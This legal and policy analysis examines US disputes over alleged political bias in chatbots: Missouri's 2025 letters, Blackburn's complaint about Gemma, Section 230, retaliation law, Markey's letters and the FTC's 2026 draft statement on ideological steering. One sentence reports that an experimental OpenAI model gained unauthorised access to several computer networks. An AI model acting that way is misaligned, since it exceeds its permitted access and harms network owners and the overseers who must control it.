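Bailey would have done better to challenge a specific factual statement. Missouri law treats a half-truth as a misrepresentation when the missing fact is material, so he could have tried challenging Gemini's passage about Charlottesville on that ground. He did not mention Charlottesville in his letter to Microsoft.

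The ranking also probably would not mislead many buyers. Someone who asks for a list "from best to worst" has asked for a judgement. Some users will treat whatever a chatbot produces as fact, but under the state's definition, whether a fact is material depends largely on whether it would influence a purchase or other behaviour. Trump's place on one list probably would not do that, though a general political slant might.

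FIRE, a free-speech group, objected that consumer law is meant for things like faulty toasters and false advertising, and that Bailey had used it to treat political speech as fraud. FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* warned that a single politically sensitive answer could now lead to an investigation. This criticism is strong against a case based on the ranking itself but weaker against one based on a company's advertising, because FIRE agrees that consumer law should cover false advertising.

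Bailey's choice of companies made the advertising theory harder to believe. He wrote to Microsoft, whose chatbot had declined to judge, but not to xAI or DeepSeek, whose chatbots ranked Trump first. An inquiry into companies that present political judgements as facts would have included both xAI and DeepSeek. Platformer added that a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler" was then in the news. This was xAI's Grok, so a concern about antisemitism would have been another reason to write to xAI.

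### Blackburn's complaint about Gemma

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, gave a much better example in a letter to Google's chief executive on 30 October 2025. Blackburn (2025) described how Gemma, a Google model that developers can download, responded when asked whether she had been accused of rape. Gemma made up an accusation involving a state trooper, dated it to a 1987 campaign for the state senate, and gave links to news stories that did not exist. Nobody had made such an accusation, and her campaign was in 1998. One can show that this answer was false without deciding what political neutrality means.

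Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web tool for developers, within days, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio After Senator Blackburn Accuses Model* (2025). Google told her that all large language models "hallucinate", or invent facts. Her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) gives her reply that developers had already copied the model into hundreds of applications. She also reported that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google could have prevented the error.

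The Gemini result suggests that Google can reduce such errors, but it is poor evidence for Blackburn's other charge, that the answer was part of a "pattern of bias against conservatives". A company that wanted to smear her would probably have used its main chatbot. She allowed that biased training data might be to blame instead. But her October letter did not compare the answer with what Gemma makes up about Democrats, and a model that makes things up about everybody could have produced the same answer.

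Someone falsely accused in this way can sue for defamation without having to prove political bias. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google on those grounds.

### Section 230 does not require neutrality

Bailey also suggested that the companies might lose the "safe harbor" that federal law gives to "neutral publishers" because of biased answers. He was referring to Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.

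Section 230 immunity depends on who created the content, not on whether the service is neutral. A social network isn't automatically liable for a user's post, even if its moderation is biased. A chatbot generates its own text, so Section 230 may not protect the company that runs it, as Brown explained. Bailey's warning fails either way, because the company has no immunity to lose if the law doesn't cover a chatbot's words, and political bias doesn't remove the immunity if it does. Even without immunity, Missouri would still have to show that the chatbot's answer broke some other law.

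In the press release, Bailey's office correctly distinguished hosting other people's content from creating one's own. It also said the AI content was "falsely advertised as neutral fact", which might matter under the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act but is irrelevant to Section 230. That section's immunity would be an awkward defence for the companies, because they would have to argue that the words came from somebody else, while their First Amendment defence is easier if the words are their own. A chatbot that quotes a web page is a harder case, because another person wrote part of the answer.

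### When an investigation becomes retaliation

The main legal objection to Bailey's letters was constitutional. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago Law School, applying *Vullo*, told Platformer that Bailey could not threaten a consumer-protection case to change how chatbots rank Trump. In *Murthy*, Missouri had itself accused the Biden administration of unlawful pressure.

A closely related precedent was less than six weeks old. In November 2023 Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative misinformation, reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's platform X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. X sued. On the same day the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation under his state's deceptive-practices law, and his office soon demanded records of the group's funding, reporting and communications. On 30 May 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld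 an order blocking the demand. Judge Edwards (2025), in *Media Matters for America v. Paxton*, applied a three-part test for retaliation:

- the plaintiff engaged in protected speech
- the official did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again
- the speech caused the official to act

Much of the evidence of Paxton's motive came from his own public statements. He had tied the investigation to the article, called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization" and urged other attorneys general to investigate it. To prove harm, Media Matters submitted sworn statements that editors had turned down articles and that outside groups had become less willing to work with it. The ruling is a somewhat weaker precedent than it looks, because Paxton had not properly disputed that he was retaliating or that his actions would deter people.

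Bailey had opened his own investigation of Media Matters and sued in March 2024 to force it to hand over documents, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Files Suit Against Media Matters for Refusal to Cooperate* (2024). The trial judge from the Texas case also blocked Bailey and, as quoted by Media Matters, called his public statements "direct evidence of retaliatory intent". Techdirt's *Judge Blocks Missouri AG's Elon-Inspired Censorial Vindictive 'Investigation' Into Media Matters* quotes the judge as writing that Bailey had "gone one step further" than Paxton by asking a state court to enforce the demand and impose a penalty. Bailey later dropped the investigation, and his office said it had found no evidence that the group broke Missouri law, according to MediaPost's *Missouri AG Drops Investigation Of Media Matters*.

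The AI companies would have had good evidence of motive too. Bailey announced the letters as a way to "push back against this new wave of censorship targeted at our President". But the companies would have had more trouble than Media Matters proving harm, even if a court treated a chatbot's ranking as protected speech. They received requests they could ignore, rather than the compulsory demand Media Matters had received. In *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022), another appeals court rejected Twitter's challenge to a similar Texas demand, partly because the company described the effect on its speech too vaguely. Judge Karen Henderson, who agreed with the result in the Media Matters case, would not have counted the group's own cautious editing as an injury. An AI company that adjusted its chatbot after a letter could face the same objection.

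The Supreme Court has since made compulsory demands easier to challenge. In April 2026 it ruled unanimously for a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres whose donor lists New Jersey had subpoenaed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026). The centres could challenge the subpoena before a court enforced it because issuing it had already burdened their freedom of association by deterring donors, according to Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. That reasoning does not obviously extend to a letter asking for voluntary answers about a chatbot.

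### What followed

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer asked them about the letters. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous" and doubted that winning in court was the main goal. Officials can use such requests to find embarrassing internal messages and shame a company into changing its policies.

Bailey left in September 2025 to become co-deputy director of the FBI. According to FIRE, he had filed no lawsuit over the rankings. Digital Policy Alert's *Missouri Attorney General requested infomation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta* lists no step after 9 July 2025, though it might not include private replies from the companies. Bailey's successor, Catherine Hanaway, does not appear to have pursued the matter publicly.

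There is also little sign that other Republican attorneys general took up the bias theory, though they have investigated OpenAI for other reasons. In April 2026 Florida's James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into claims that ChatGPT had advised the gunman in the Florida State University shooting on weapons and timing, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). That August the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026), including Missouri, wrote to OpenAI about an experimental model that had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks.

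## Democratic opposition: Ed Markey's 2025 letters and the attorneys general's 2026 comment

Two weeks after Missouri's letters, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged six AI companies to resist Republican pressure over their chatbots' politics. A year later, 21 Democratic attorneys general asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to abandon a plan to treat hidden ideological steering of AI as consumer deception. Markey denied that chatbots lean left and based his argument on the First Amendment, while the attorneys general accepted that AI systems have biases, did not mention the First Amendment, and mainly defended their states' power to regulate AI.

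### Markey's case that the charge is baseless

Markey (2025) wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI on 23 July, the day Trump issued the procurement order. He urged each of them not to become a "pawn" of Trump. Apart from names and addresses, the letters differ only in that the one to Elon Musk describes Grok as "developed by your company". Markey asked no questions and requested no documents, and it is unclear whether any of the companies replied.

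Markey called the belief that chatbots are "woke" and biased against Trump "factually baseless". His main evidence was a post of 1 May 2025 in which Grok wrote that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". This is weak evidence even about Grok, because a chatbot cannot inspect its own training and may be repeating what people have written about it online. Musk's own statements are better evidence. He has publicly admitted to intervening when Grok's answers upset him, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. But even if xAI pushed Grok to the right, other developers' chatbots could still lean left. Markey also accused Republicans of relying on anecdotes, though his own only evidence about a chatbot was a single post.

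The studies Markey cited are about social media, and none measured a chatbot's answers. One found that X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system flagged Republicans for misinformation more often than Democrats. Another, in *Nature*, argued that a platform could penalise more conservatives without any political bias if conservatives shared more misinformation. A third found that posts by Musk and selected conservative accounts gained views on X around the time Musk endorsed Trump.

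The first two suggest that an accurate chatbot might contradict one party more often than the other. Markey would have needed to compare chatbots' answers with the facts to make that case. Most tests have found a left slant, so "baseless" is the wrong word for Republicans' claims of bias, although some of what they call bias may well be accuracy.

Markey made a stronger argument when he accused Republicans of a double standard. He wrote that they would have opened an investigation if ChatGPT or Gemini had described being trained to appeal to the left. Missouri's decision not to write to xAI supports his argument.

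### What the government may require of the AI it buys

Markey also claimed that Republicans could not use state power to change a chatbot's politics even if the charge of bias were true. He argued that many of the companies had a strong incentive to avoid upsetting the administration because they had federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars.

The government has a lot of freedom to specify what it buys. An agency that wants a chatbot to summarise regulations without political comment can ask for one, much as it could tell a contractor how to write a report. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, three civil-liberties groups that strongly oppose the administration's AI policy, concede in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the order "may well be permissible" for models that the government itself procures.

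The limits come from Supreme Court cases about federal grants. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court allowed the government to bar family-planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion within a federally funded project. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that denied funding to groups fighting HIV/AIDS unless they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The government may define the programme it pays for, but may not use the money to control what the recipient says outside it. Courts might give the government more room when it is a customer, though contractors have some protection too. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment protects them against officials who end a contract in retaliation for their speech.

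Under these rules, an agency could probably ask for a version of ChatGPT with a neutral system prompt. It would have a much weaker case for refusing to buy ChatGPT because it disliked the public version's answers about Trump. Cases between these two are harder to judge. Companies often sell the same underlying model to agencies and the public, and may find it cheaper to retrain that model than to maintain two. The order would then affect public chatbots even if no official asked for that.

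A federal purchasing rule proposed in June 2026 would not fix this problem. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring contractors to develop and monitor the model as a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". This duty applies to the model itself, which the contractor may also sell to other customers.

Markey was therefore right to worry about speech outside the contracts, but "patently unconstitutional" overstates his case. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF cited no ruling on the order when they discussed its legality in July 2026, which suggests no court had ruled on it. An AI company would be the obvious plaintiff, but it would have to sue the federal government, a large customer.

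### The FTC's theory of deception

Unlike the procurement order, the FTC's proposal would affect the private market, although it originated in a dispute about state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules. Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order on 11 December. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the order's main instructions were for the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard, and for the FTC to explain within 90 days when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

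The FTC missed that deadline by almost four months. On 1 July 2026 it published its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The vote was 2–0 (FTC, 2026), and the commission had no Democratic members.

The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out how the FTC would apply this to AI:

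- AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to produce the best answer possible.
- Customers therefore reasonably expect truthful answers, without hidden ideological aims.
- A company that secretly steers its system towards such an aim misleads them.

The FTC gives the example of a developer that trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations would not count, because the company did not intend them, but it could still be liable for misrepresenting how often they occur.

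Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, points out that the theory covers what companies claim about their chatbots, not what the chatbots say. A company could therefore build an openly left-wing chatbot. But the FTC finds an implied promise of neutrality in nearly all AI marketing, so a company that has never mentioned politics might still need a disclaimer. The implied promise supplies what was missing from Missouri's case, in which Bailey quoted no promise that Microsoft had made.

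The FTC's evidence for the implied promise is thin. It quoted OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable" and an advertisement for Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", neither of which promises political balance. As evidence of what consumers expect, it cited a news article about Anthropic's finding that 8.7% of users check important facts in their conversations with Claude, and inferred that people accept AI answers without further checking over 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues objected that the other users might just be busy or lazy. They might also check facts elsewhere. The figure doesn't measure whether users expect neutrality, which the FTC could have commissioned a survey to find out.

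### The disclosure remedy

A company could avoid liability by telling users that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they would otherwise expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The more surprising the objective, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. Arnold & Porter said it is unclear whether a company could simply state that it designs its outputs to comply with anti-discrimination law.

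Critics call this compelled speech. The government can generally make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their products. But the FTC would have a developer that adjusts its model tell customers that they are not getting the best answer possible, which is the FTC's opinion of the product. The developer usually thinks the adjustment improves the answers.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF suggested requiring companies to publish their system prompts instead. The text already exists, so a company would not have to characterise its own politics. In a 2026 study, 89% of participants supported some degree of disclosure. Publishing system prompts is a better remedy for hidden instructions, but it would do less about a slant that the company introduced in training, which need not appear in the prompt.

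### Colorado's AI law

The December order singled out Colorado, whose 2024 AI law required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced that law in May 2026, weeks before it was to take effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The new law covers automated tools for important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and health care, which have little to do with a chatbot's opinion of Trump.

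The FTC objected to the new version because it might make developers liable when a customer's use of their product has a discriminatory result. A developer could respond by secretly altering its system's outputs. The FTC wrote that complying with state law would be no defence to deception, and that federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law "to the extent it conflicts".

But the FTC's disclosure remedy largely removes the conflict. A developer could change its outputs to satisfy Colorado, tell its customers that it had done so, and obey both laws. The FTC would then have to argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purposes of the FTC Act. Moriarty recalled that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called that type of preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The FTC might reply that full disclosure is too difficult in practice. It stopped short of declaring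 that federal law preempts Colorado's.

### What the attorneys general argued

On 31 July 2026, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell (2026) filed a joint comment with the attorneys general of 19 other states, including Colorado, California and New York, and the District of Columbia. They asked the FTC not to adopt the statement and to propose a revised one. They agreed with the FTC that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models, and that the law may hold companies accountable for those claims.

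Their first objection was that AI has no neutral starting point for a developer to distort, because everything that shapes a model has "its own ideological or statistical biases". Correcting a bias can make a system more accurate. They cited a genetic risk tool that works less well for nonwhite patients because its training data lacked racial diversity.

That example is convincing, but the attorneys general took the argument too far. They wrote that none of the other changes they listed, such as blocking help with weapons of mass destruction and complying with anti-discrimination law, reduces accuracy. Some might. If a developer changes a hiring tool so that different groups pass at similar rates, its predictions could become more or less accurate, depending on why the rates differed. The FTC is worried about the cases where they become less accurate. The attorneys general could have admitted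 that this sometimes happens and argued that preventing discrimination justifies some loss of accuracy.

They also argued that customers expect products to comply with the law. They pointed to a company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle federal claims over a recruitment tool that screened out applicants above a certain age. An employer buying such software presumably does not want to be sued. The argument is plausible, but they cited no survey of consumers' expectations either.

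The attorneys general wanted the FTC to keep more power over hallucinations than it had proposed to use. They argued that developers may eventually be able to prevent many of these errors, and that failing to do so would then be a design choice. The FTC's broad exemption could protect companies that made that choice.

Much of the rest of the comment concerns preemption. The FTC Act has no clause overriding state law, unlike the federal law on cigarette labels, and states have enforced their own consumer-protection laws alongside it for decades. The attorneys general wrote that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted. That is slightly too broad, since the Supreme Court wrote in the first of its cases they cite that an agency may preempt state law when it acts within powers that Congress gave it. But a policy statement does not have the force of law, so the FTC could not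 preempt Colorado's law merely by publishing one.

These officials did not make a First Amendment argument, though almost every other critic did. The argument would have been awkward for them, because if designing a chatbot is protected expression, state rules about its outputs are vulnerable too, and xAI has sued over Colorado's law. The attorneys general also wrote that governments should use "all available tools" to manage AI companies' power. Their reasoning would not prevent a state from suing a company that falsely advertised its chatbot as neutral, which is the case Bailey said he was exploring.

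No Republican attorney general is known to have filed a comment. Many of them had opposed federal preemption a few months earlier. Attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia, led by Utah, New Hampshire and others, asked Congress not to block state AI laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Tennessee and Utah then joined a similar letter to the FCC, according to National Law Review's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025). Republican attorneys general may have disliked the FTC's claim about state law but sympathised with its complaint about political slant.

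### The case for the proposal and the other objections

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop. The America First Legal Foundation, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the agency to adopt the statement in full. It argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had programmed liberal values into their models as though they were neutral, and that a reasonable customer would not expect this from a product advertised as useful and reliable.

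In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) made a more moderate case. He supported parts of the statement because people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers had unexpected objectives, but he thought other parts departed from the FTC's established approach. Szóka and colleagues, who oppose the whole plan, replied in effect that customers can protect themselves by comparing the answers of rival chatbots. But the FTC, unlike customers, can demand the internal records that would reveal whether a slant was deliberate, which is probably the best argument for giving it some role.

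Several free-market groups share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws but rejected its plan. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer counted more than 1,800 pending AI measures, most of them in the states, and asked Congress for a national framework, but did not want the FTC to police speech in the meantime. The Cato Institute argued that Americans disagree about so many subjects that any chatbot will disappoint a large group of users, and that a later administration could use the same power to favour answers that affirm gender identity. The Washington Legal Foundation also asked the FTC to withdraw the statement (*In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026).

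Szóka and colleagues cited a 2004 case in which activists asked the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he saw no way to assess the slogan without evaluating the news itself. Szóka and colleagues also cited *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that government has no business trying to "un-bias" private expression. They concluded that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity".

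That is true of a vague slogan, but not of every promise. In one of their own examples, a case against the publisher Agora, a court found that an advertisement for a diabetes book was misleading because it promised a method that had "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of the method was about diet. The court did not have to decide whether the method worked. Similarly, if a company advertised that it gave its chatbot no political instructions, the FTC could check the system prompt and training records without deciding which political answers were correct. But the marketing the FTC quoted contains no such promise.

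The FTC's choice of examples adds to the suspicion that it cares about only one side, and supports Markey's accusation of a double standard better than anything in his letters. The FTC warned about "equity" and "historical injustices", and cited Anthropic more than half a dozen times, according to CyberScoop. It did not discuss Musk's interventions in Grok and mentioned the chatbot only in a footnote quoting an advertisement. A regulator concerned about owners secretly steering their chatbots would have had good reason to start with Musk.

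Ferguson had also previously taken a narrower view of Section 5. He dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department, writing that the complaint's use of Section 5 conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, so there may be a good reason for the difference between his positions. But states that sued Snap around the same time alleged that it had falsely advertised the chatbot as safe for children, which is a much more conventional deception claim.

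In Congress, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, asked the FTC to revise the statement rather than drop it. They proposed a safe harbour for companies that act in good faith to prevent unlawful discrimination or reduce harmful stereotypes (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Lawler Urge FTC to Protect Anti-Discrimination Safeguards in AI*, 2026). Protecting efforts to prevent unlawful discrimination would address one of the attorneys general's main concerns. Protecting efforts to reduce stereotypes would be harder for the FTC to accept, because people disagree about which statements are stereotypes, and a broad reading could exempt much of the steering the FTC wants to stop.

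The Federal Register still listed the FTC statement as a proposal on 31 August 2026, and it is unclear whether the commission has adopted it since. Even a draft may lead an AI company to change its chatbot to avoid an investigation. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF cited *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that a state commission's non-binding notices to booksellers could suppress speech because of the implied threat of prosecution.
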